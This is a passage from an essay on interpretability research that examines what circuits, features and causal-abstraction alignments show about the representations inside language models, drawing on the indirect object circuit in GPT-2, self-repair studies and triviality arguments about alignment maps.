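One response is that these findings count only against the idea of a single correct list of features. Whether a direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge depends on what it tracks and what changes when someone intervenes on it. If it passes those tests, it doesn't matter that another autoencoder doesn't find it. Splitting isn't a problem either, because a network could have one vehicle for San Francisco and others for particular places in the city. The stable half of Gerasimov and colleagues' features fits this response well, since those features appear in nearly every run and the predictions depend more on them than on the rest.

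Another response is that many features are not representations at all, because a representation has to be a state that the system uses. Suppose later layers respond to a position in the weekday plane. One autoencoder might place a direction at Tuesday and another might place one between Tuesday and Wednesday. Both directions would carry information about the day, and steering with either might change the answer, but the network would use neither as a unit. Similarly, if later layers respond separately to "German", "scientist" and "famous", then the Einstein feature is only a convenient name for a combination that the network never uses as a whole.

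Each response is probably right about some features, and interventions can help sort them. For the weekdays, researchers could swap one feature's value between a prompt about Monday and a prompt about Thursday, and then swap the activation's whole position in the plane. If only the second swap gives the answer that fits Thursday, the position in the plane is what represents the day. Engels and colleagues' results already suggest this. For Einstein, researchers could replace the feature with the sum of its simpler components, leaving out the remainder. If the model still completes sentences about relativity correctly, the components are enough. If it confuses Einstein with other famous German scientists, the feature carries information that its components lack, which strengthens the case that it represents Einstein.

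## What does a circuit show that its parts do not?

Suppose one part of a language model copies names into the output and another detects names that have occurred twice. The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the detector directs the copying away from repeated names, the model outputs "Mary", and if it directs the copying towards them, the model outputs "John". The parts are the same in both cases, so a description of a circuit also has to include how the parts depend on each other.

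Hu and colleagues distinguish claims about causal relevance, causal role and organisation, which researchers often conflate. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the network's behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and organisation is how these roles depend on one another. Most of the tests so far, such as ablating unit 776 or steering with the bridge feature, establish relevance but only hint at role.

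### The indirect object circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the best-known attempt to work out such an organisation in a language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. They called the task indirect object identification and built sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which for this sentence is

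log [ p(Mary) / p(John) ].

The logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3 per cent of sentences. The model is old and small, but researchers still use it and this task as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At every token, a head computes a query, compares it with the keys of the tokens so far, and copies information mainly from the tokens that match best. An explanation of what a head does must therefore cover both where it attends and what it copies.

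An ordinary interchange intervention on a head changes everything downstream, so it can't show which later component depends on the head. Wang and colleagues used a narrower version, path patching, which tests the link between one head and one chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and store the activations.
2. Run the original again, but give the head its output from the copy. Hold every other head at its original value, and record what the receiver would now compute.
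3. Run the original once more with only the receiver changed to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had the largest direct effect in favour of the right name. These "Name Movers" put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated each one attending fully to a single name. That name was among the five most likely outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

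Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Movers attend to "Mary". They used path patching into the Name Movers' queries and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched these four, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John". They named these heads S-Inhibition heads, with S for "subject". They then traced further back to find the rest of the circuit, which has 26 heads in total, in seven classes.

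| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
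| Name Mover | 3 | At the last word, copy the name they attend to |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name when the Name Movers are missing |

### What belongs to a head and what to the arrangement

A Name Mover head copies whichever name it attends to into its output, so its role does not favour "Mary" over "John".

The S-Inhibition heads carry information about what to avoid. To find out what kind, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. They found a position signal (where the repeated name first occurred) and a weaker token signal (which name it was). The results roughly fit

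logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T.

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name's position. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals inverted, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The Name Movers were intact, but they copied the wrong name because their input directed them to it, much as in the imagined model above.

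The position signal comes from the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with altered positions caused at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-Inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8 per cent of that drop. So these heads mostly pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself.

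The Induction heads show that a head's role can depend on what receives its output. Elsewhere, they help a model continue repeated sequences by making "B" more likely after "A B … A". In this circuit, the S-Inhibition heads use the Induction heads' output as a pointer. Studying Induction heads only on repeated sequences would give the wrong idea of what they contribute here. This fits Smith's suggestion that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network.

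Wang and colleagues found no head that marks "Mary" as the indirect object, or even as the name that occurs only once. The model detects that "John" is repeated, and where, then arrives at "Mary" by avoiding "John". If anything represents "the unrepeated name", it is the way the heads are arranged in the circuit.

The arrangement does not seem to represent the *indirect object*, because an extra mention of Mary can change the model's answer. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift, the model preferred "John" in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. The S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", as expected if they respond to repetition and not to grammar.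 However, Wang and colleagues did not trace the full mechanism for these passages, and GPT-2 might track indirect objects elsewhere for other purposes.

### How much the circuit leaves out

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit against three standards. F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, and C is the circuit, with all heads outside it set to their average values.

*Faithfulness* requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit, without the Backup and Negative Name Movers and a few others, had a gap of only 0.1, so faithfulness alone would favour the smaller circuit.

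*Completeness* requires the two to stay close when researchers remove the same heads K from both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K.

Removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model exposes missing backups, because the full model would still perform well after a removal that impaired the circuit. The gap between them was small when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Unidentified components outside the circuit must therefore be able to do much of the task.

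*Minimality* requires every head to matter in some setting. Each one did, by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

The circuit also includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place when they studied it. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads do not perform it alone.

### From Dallas to Austin

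Anthropic's more recent work builds circuits out of features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced attribution graphs, which show how features affect each other and the output on a single prompt. To make one, researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs that approximates them with sparse, more interpretable features. They add error terms for whatever the replacement misses, keep the original attention patterns fixed, and trace the effect of each feature on later ones. Because the graph describes the replacement, they have to test it on the original model.

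Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or through a memorised direct link from Dallas to Austin. The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin".

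The graph predicts that inhibiting the "Dallas" features would weaken "Texas" but not "say a capital", and that inhibiting the "capital" features would do the opposite. Both predictions held in the original model. It named other state capitals when "Dallas" was inhibited, and gave answers that were not capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the intermediate step directly. In the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the same prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Memorising "Dallas, so Austin" would not produce this answer. The swap suggests that later steps return the capital of whichever state is represented at that point. That relation between state and capital isn't part of the "Texas" features, which don't specify what the model should do with Texas.

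The evidence has some weaknesses. Lindsey and colleagues inhibit features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values, which probably fails the matching condition. Their method also holds early layers at the altered values, which guarantees some of the agreement with the graph. They therefore rely most on the changes in the model's answers. They chose their examples from the successes and estimate that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

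Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out what those patterns depend on. A graph for the sentence about Mary and John would take the Name Movers' attention to "Mary" as given, but most of Wang and colleagues' circuit explains why those heads attend to "Mary" and not "John".

### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, even though the intact model had relied on those heads. Other heads now had larger direct effects on the output, and one of the two Negative Name Movers even began to favour the right name.

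Before the ablation, the eight Backup Name Movers behaved in different ways. Four already acted much like Name Movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly attended to "John". The name "Backup" describes what they do after the ablation, and their role in the intact network may be different.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could favour networks with spare components. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". In their examples, when they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the favoured answer, also lowered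 it less.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less harm than losing only its direct contribution to the output, even though ablation also removes what the layer passes to later layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual heads on ordinary text. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. They defined

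self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. This self-repair occurred for heads in many models, especially in later layers, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model predicted the token better without the head. An average over many sentences can therefore hide cases where a head mattered a lot.

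Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair did not come from any other component taking over. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

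Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by 0.51 − 0.2 = 0.31, almost 0.2 less than the head contributed, although no other head has changed. A small effect of ablation therefore doesn't prove that a second vehicle carries the same content.

### When patching and ablation disagree

Compensation is not the only reason why an ablation can suggest that a component is unimportant. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree even in a model where nothing compensates. The model adds up contributions from several components to get a score,

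s(x) = r(x) + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …,

and gives one answer if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Here αᵢ(x) is the activity of component i on input x, βᵢ is its weight in the decision, and r(x) is everything else. Take an input A with a positive score and an input B with a negative one. In a run on B,

- patching in component i's value from A changes the score by βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)), and
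- ablating component i changes it by −βᵢαᵢ(B).

Patching measures how much the component differs between the inputs, while ablation measures how much it contributes on one of them, so either measurement can be large when the other is small.

Suppose two components each have weight 1 and take the value 1 on A and −½ on B, and r(x) is zero. The score is then 2 on A and −1 on B. Patching either component's value from A into B gives 1 − ½ = ½, which flips the answer. Ablating either one on B gives −½, which does not. Each component therefore seems sufficient to settle the answer when patched, but unnecessary when ablated.

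Khemais found the same pattern in a small trained transformer that had to look up the value paired with a key. Some prompts disguised the key, so the network had to decode it first. Patching a single site flipped the answer in 85 per cent of cases. After Khemais ablated the weights feeding that site, the network still got 57 per cent of the relevant prompts right. Almost all its errors were the answers one gets by looking up the disguised key without decoding it. The type of error, unlike the size of the effect, shows that the site helps decode the key rather than look up its value.

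Patching and ablation can also disagree in the opposite direction. Patching a component that has the same value on both inputs has no effect, but ablating it may badly damage the model's performance. Patching is usually the better guide to representation, since a component that never varies with whether the subject is singular or plural cannot carry that information. Ablation is better for testing whether the model needs the component.

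Nothing in Khemais's model reacts to the ablation, but in real models both problems can occur together. Khemais cites another 2026 study, in which Gong and colleagues found in nine models that dormant backups distort the usual scores of a component's importance.

### Causes that a single test cannot find

Backup heads resemble preemption, a standard puzzle in the philosophy of causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it anyway. Researchers can find the backup by ablating the first cause and repeating the search, as Wang and colleagues did.

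If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either alone would break it, the break is overdetermined, and removing one rock changes nothing. Similarly, two neurons in a network might each be enough to push a later neuron close to its maximum. A search that ablates one neuron at a time could then miss both. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown this in a large language model, where contributions usually add up and so can be detected individually. He recommends testing groups of components, and activating normally inactive components as well as ablating active ones.

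Mueller also recommends more varied inputs. Suppose one neuron detects words about geography and another detects words about politics, and both help the model name countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two neurons might always be active together, so researchers couldn't tell their roles apart.

Wang and colleagues' circuit shows that the choice of replacement input can hide a component's effect. A researcher who tested the Duplicate Token and Induction heads only by swapping in different names at the same positions would have found almost no effect and might have dismissed the heads, but an effect appeared when the positions changed. The same issue affected the choice of averages for ablation. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names because a name always repeats in the task sentences, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that there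 was a repeat.

Mueller raises a further problem with circuits. Feature A can affect feature B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder. An arrow in a circuit therefore supports a claim only about the two parts it connects, and a claim about the whole path needs its own test. The swap from Texas to California provides such a test because Lindsey and colleagues checked the final answer.

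However, keeping only the components that affect the final output can hide how the model builds an intermediate step. An earlier circuit for how Pythia-70m continues numbered lists included a feature for "the next item", but did not show how the model computed it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the final output, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

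### Songbirds and mice

Neuroscientists have had to design experiments around similar problems. Hu and colleagues describe a zebra finch study by Otchy and colleagues (2015) in which briefly silencing a song region disrupted singing at once, but permanently destroying it disrupted singing only temporarily. The difference arose because sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream of the region.

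Brief silencing can show that an intact bird's singing depends on that region staying as it is, but the region may not produce the song, since its sudden absence could instead disrupt other regions. The permanent lesion can show that a bird is able to sing without the region, though the region may still have contributed before the lesion if other circuits have since adjusted. Together, the results suggest that brief silencing exaggerates the region's own role in singing.

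Ablating a head is more like brief silencing than a lesion, because the network's weights do not change afterwards. Training the network further without the head would be the closest equivalent of a lesion. But self-repair can happen within a single run, making the head look less important than it was. Researchers can therefore overestimate or underestimate a head's importance. In a network, unlike in a finch, they can hold the later components at their normal values and measure only the head's direct contribution.

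The other experiment concerned organisation. Hu and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, the activity of neurons in part of the motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. Each side might maintain this activity by itself, the two might keep redundant copies, or each might depend on the other.

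When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay.

The plan survives when one side is silenced, but this result doesn't show what restores it. The silenced side might recover unaided, or a third region might supply the missing information. Both explanations are unlikely because they predict that the plan would also recover after both sides are silenced, and it does not. Silencing both sides would not by itself show whether one side is enough to maintain the plan. Together, the two results support the view that the sides are partly redundant modules, each able to maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

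The corresponding experiment in GPT-2 would ablate the Name Movers alone, their backups alone, and both together. The mouse experiment also measured neural activity as well as the eventual movement. Researchers could record what the backups write after each ablation, which would help distinguish heads that take over the copying from heads that have a larger effect only because the residual stream has shrunk.

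### When many circuits fit

Even with careful interventions, more than one circuit may fit the results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed every possible circuit in the network, ran each one with everything else removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

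Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron might have the value 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It computes OR if all values above ½ count as "on", and AND if only values above 1½ do. They required the gates in a circuit to fit together, so that the labels in one layer determined those in the next. The circuits still had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

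As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so the problem may be less severe in models that have to do many things. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

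These counts partly reflect a lenient test. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers by itself, and two parallel circuits can each do that. If the network uses both, either one alone would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness standard. The many interpretations of a single circuit are a bigger problem for claims about concepts, because each assigns it a different content.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, a circuit is an adequate explanation if we can use it to turn "Austin" into "Sacramento", even if another circuit would let us do the same.

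That is a good reply for someone who wants to edit a model. It is less helpful for someone who claims that a neuron represents OR, since it represents AND under an equally successful account. They could look for an experiment in which the two accounts predict different results. If the neuron functions as OR, its values for one active input and for two should be interchangeable. If it functions as AND, its values for one active input and for none should be. Swapping these values between runs could favour one account, but such tests don't always rule out all the others. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on their XOR network and found 159 mappings that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm.

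When several accounts fit the evidence, researchers can still claim what the accounts have in common. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, while the components carrying it out changed. Here, the evidence for how the computation is organised is stronger than the evidence that any particular head has to fill a given role.

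## Does matching a network to an algorithm show that it uses the algorithm's concepts?

Researchers can write down an algorithm that the whole network might follow, instead of tracing a circuit head by head. They then look for something in the network that behaves like each step of the algorithm, such as "check whether the first two items are the same". If they find it, they may conclude that the network represents the algorithm's concepts, such as sameness.

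Causal abstraction is the theory of when a network matches an algorithm. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects once we translate between them. How much we can learn from a match depends on which translations we allow.

### Networks and algorithms as causal models

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both networks and algorithms as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are neurons and the rules come from the weights. In an algorithm, the variables are the results of its steps. Running the model means starting from the inputs and applying the rules until every variable has a value.

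An intervention replaces some of the rules. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant. For example, an interchange intervention fixes it at a value from another run. Other interventions rewrite a rule, for instance by making a variable depend on different inputs.

Call the network L (for "low-level") and the algorithm H (for "high-level"). Comparing them takes two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if

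τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention i under consideration. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes have to lead to the same state.

Two special cases matter for claims about concepts:

- **Constructive abstraction.** Each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, which alone determines its value. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none.
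- **Abstraction under translation.** We first describe the network's activations in new variables, using any one-to-one function. The algorithm then has to be a constructive abstraction of the network under this new description.

The function that translates the activations is the alignment map. It could be as simple as a rotation of a layer's axes.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal Abstraction* that every constructive abstraction combines three simplifications: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. They illustrate merging values with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Merging the shades into "red" removes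 a distinction that makes no difference to the bird's behaviour.

### The same-or-different task

Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of items and must judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The right answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or differ in both, and "no" otherwise. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

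An obvious algorithm makes three comparisons. With inputs A₁ to A₄,

- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise;
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise;
- C = 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues also build a small network by hand. Its first hidden layer has four units, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

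Write p for h₁ + h₂ and q for h₃ + h₄. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, then p is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it matches, and q does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output is

y = ReLU[ ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p) − 0.99p − 0.99q ],

which we read as "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if it is positive. The last two weights have to be negative. When both pairs differ, the sum inside the brackets is −1.98, so y is 0 and the answer is "yes". With weights of +0.99, y would be 1.98 and the answer would be wrong.

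To compare the network with the algorithm, let h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. Each variable is 1 if its two units are equal. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. The table shows two ordinary runs and then an interchange intervention, which repeats run 1 with the first comparison taken from run 2.

| | Inputs | h₁ to h₄ | y | Network | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm |
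|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| Run 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| Run 1 with the swap | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0 | yes |

The answer after the swap is "yes", although both original runs gave "no", so the swap didn't just carry over run 2's answer. It changed one comparison, and the rest of the network combined the new value with the unchanged one as the algorithm would. On inputs of 0 and 1, the network and the algorithm agree after every swap of this kind.

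### Why the content belongs to a pair of units or a direction

Neither h₁ nor h₂ alone can represent "the first two items are the same". The unit h₁ is 1 only when the first item is 1 and the second is 0, so it is 0 both when the items match and when the first is 0 and the second is 1.

An interchange on h₁ alone fails for this reason. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 0, 0, so that the network answers "no". We replace h₁ with its value from a run in which the first pair matches. h₁ is 0 in both runs, so the network still answers "no". But setting B₁ to 1 in the algorithm changes its answer to "yes". If we replace both h₁ and h₂ with their values from that run, the network answers "yes" too.

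The vehicle is therefore the pair of units. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a vehicle takes its content from the algorithm's variable, provided that the inputs and outputs already have content. They also check the algorithm's variables against Harding's criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation. For example, if an experimenter sets B₂ to 0 when the second pair matches, B₂ misrepresents that pair and the final answer is wrong.

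This works only for combinations of values that some input produces. No possible input makes h₁ and h₂ positive at once. If we force both to 1, they are equal, so they translate to "same". But p is now 2, which the network treats as a larger difference than usual. When the second pair matches, the network answers "no" where the algorithm would answer "yes". A constructive abstraction can leave such combinations untranslated, which serves much the same purpose as the matching condition in matched interlevel experiments.

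Networks that learn from examples rarely match an algorithm this neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on networks trained on this task, in which no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but a match appeared after researchers rotated a layer's axes.

*Causal Abstraction* has a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a layer stores two quantities, a and b, in two neurons as

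y₁ = a cos 20° + b sin 20° and y₂ = −a sin 20° + b cos 20°.

Each neuron mixes both quantities. Raising a from 0 to 1 adds about 0.94 to the first neuron and subtracts about 0.34 from the second, so swapping one neuron between runs would disturb both a and b. Turning the axes back by 20 degrees separates them:

a = y₁ cos 20° − y₂ sin 20°.

A researcher can now rotate the activation, swap *a* alone, and rotate back. The vehicle for *a* is a direction that combines both neurons, like the directions for plural subjects in BERT. A researcher who tested only groups of neurons would have missed it.

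### Any network can match any algorithm that solves its task

The definition of abstraction under translation allows any one-to-one function, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes matches far too easy to come by. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
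3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would make the rest of the network produce it.
4. The network is large enough. Each variable of the algorithm can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, there is always an alignment map under which the network matches the algorithm on every interchange intervention. The algorithm must also give the right answers, but it can reach them by any steps.

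The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They think the third usually holds in practice, though it can fail in theory because a language model may be unable to rank some words first.

They build the map layer by layer. In outline, it works like this:

1. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. We can therefore describe a layer with new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole activation by itself, and with it the input.
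2. We give each variable of the algorithm one coordinate. Anyone who knows the input can work out the variable's value, so its value can be recovered from that coordinate.
3. When we swap a coordinate between two runs, the coordinates no longer agree about what the input was. No ordinary run produces this combination, so we are free to decide which activation it translates back to.
4. The combination contains enough information to work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap. We choose an activation that makes the rest of the network produce that output.

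Step 4 guarantees the match, because whoever builds the map consults the algorithm and arranges for the right answer. The network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce each output, so it doesn't need anything that works like the algorithm's intermediate steps.

If a network's internal states represent whatever variables they match, then the network would represent every intermediate variable of every algorithm for its task. Saying that it represents sameness would not distinguish it from other networks that give the same answers.

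### What the maps can learn in practice

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from data with a method called distributed alignment search. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. Training then adjusts the map until swaps in the new coordinates make the network produce the algorithm's answers. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

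They compared three kinds of map. The first used groups of neurons as they are. The second was linear, here meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The third was a non-linear network that can run backwards, so every set of new coordinates translates back to an activation.

The network for the same-or-different task had three layers of 16 units, and each item was a list of four numbers. Its accuracy on the task itself was above 99 per cent. With non-linear maps, the match to the three-comparison algorithm was nearly perfect in every layer. With linear maps, it was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Only the linear results, then, might suggest that the network makes the comparisons early and does something else by the third layer.

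The non-linear maps also reached over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

The maps didn't always succeed. An algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step scored around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the non-linear map was too small to use it.

Sutter and colleagues also studied Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. The answer is "Mary" if the order is "Mary, John, John" and "John" if it is "Mary, John, Mary". Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet a non-linear map reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models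 of every size.

In the largest model, the complexity of the map needed for a good match fell during training. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000:

| Alignment map | Match during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before any training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
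| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy |

A natural reading is that the map needs to do less of the computation as the model does more of it. The linear map's score follows the model's own performance more closely than the non-linear maps' scores do, so Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that the model encodes the order of the names linearly, though they say they cannot justify this formally.

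### How a map succeeds on a model that cannot do the task

The theorem doesn't explain the results for random models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. But the maps can succeed on these models for a similar reason. A transformer with random weights still preserves its input, so a powerful map can recover the order of the names. The model's later layers also produce different outputs for different activations, so the map can learn which activation makes them output "Mary".

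In that case, only the map has learned the task. Similarly, if a court interpreter ignores the witness and gives the correct answers, we learn nothing about what the witness knows.

The difference shows when we don't swap any values, because the map and its inverse then cancel out and the model performs as badly as before. *Causal Abstraction* notes that interchange-intervention accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when the swapped values come from the same input. A real causal abstraction has to hold in this case too, so a model that can't do the task doesn't implement an algorithm for it, even if it scores high on other swaps.

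Researchers should therefore report the model's ordinary accuracy next to the interchange score. If the score is well above the accuracy, the map itself may be producing the match. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found such a gap even with linear maps.

If a model can do the task, checking its accuracy doesn't help, since it will pass whichever algorithm we propose. Comparing it with an untrained copy is useful. If the same search matches the algorithm to the untrained copy equally well, the score doesn't show that training gave the model the algorithm's variables.

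### Rocks and walls

Philosophers have debated a version of this problem. According to one simple theory, a physical system runs a program if we can map its physical states to the program's states so that they follow one another in the right order. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this condition is far too easy to meet. A rock's physical state is always changing slightly, so we can label its state at noon "step 1" and its state a second later "step 2", so that the rock goes through the steps of any simple program. John Searle argued in 1992 that, by the same standard, a wall could count as running a word processor.

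David Chalmers replied that a system implements a program only if the mapping between them also holds for what the system *would* do in other states. The labels on the rock describe only what happened to it. Chalmers also required that the program's state have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the system, and that the parts affect one another as the components do in the program.

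Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument because the maps it describes do correctly predict what would happen under every swap.

Whether these maps also meet Chalmers's demand for separate parts depends on what counts as a part. The new coordinates are separate from one another, but each can depend on every neuron in its layer. We could count only groups of neurons as parts. The theorem would then no longer apply, but this would also exclude the rotations that seem to be needed for trained networks. It is difficult to allow these rotations without allowing every other map as well.

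### Accepting the result as a recipe for control

In a more favourable response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to treat abstraction under translation as sufficient for implementing an algorithm, at least when we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour. They draw on Woodward's theory that a good causal explanation shows how to manipulate a system. The proof describes how to make a network behave as if one step of an algorithm had come out differently while leaving the other steps alone, which is a form of control in terms that people understand.

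Their own example of a doubtful case shows what this would commit us to. It is a second circuit for the same-or-different task, with two internal parts:

- D₁ checks whether the first pair matches.
- D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs.

The output copies D₂ and nothing reads D₁, so swapping D₁ between runs never changes the output. By the usual tests, D₁ carries information that the circuit doesn't use.

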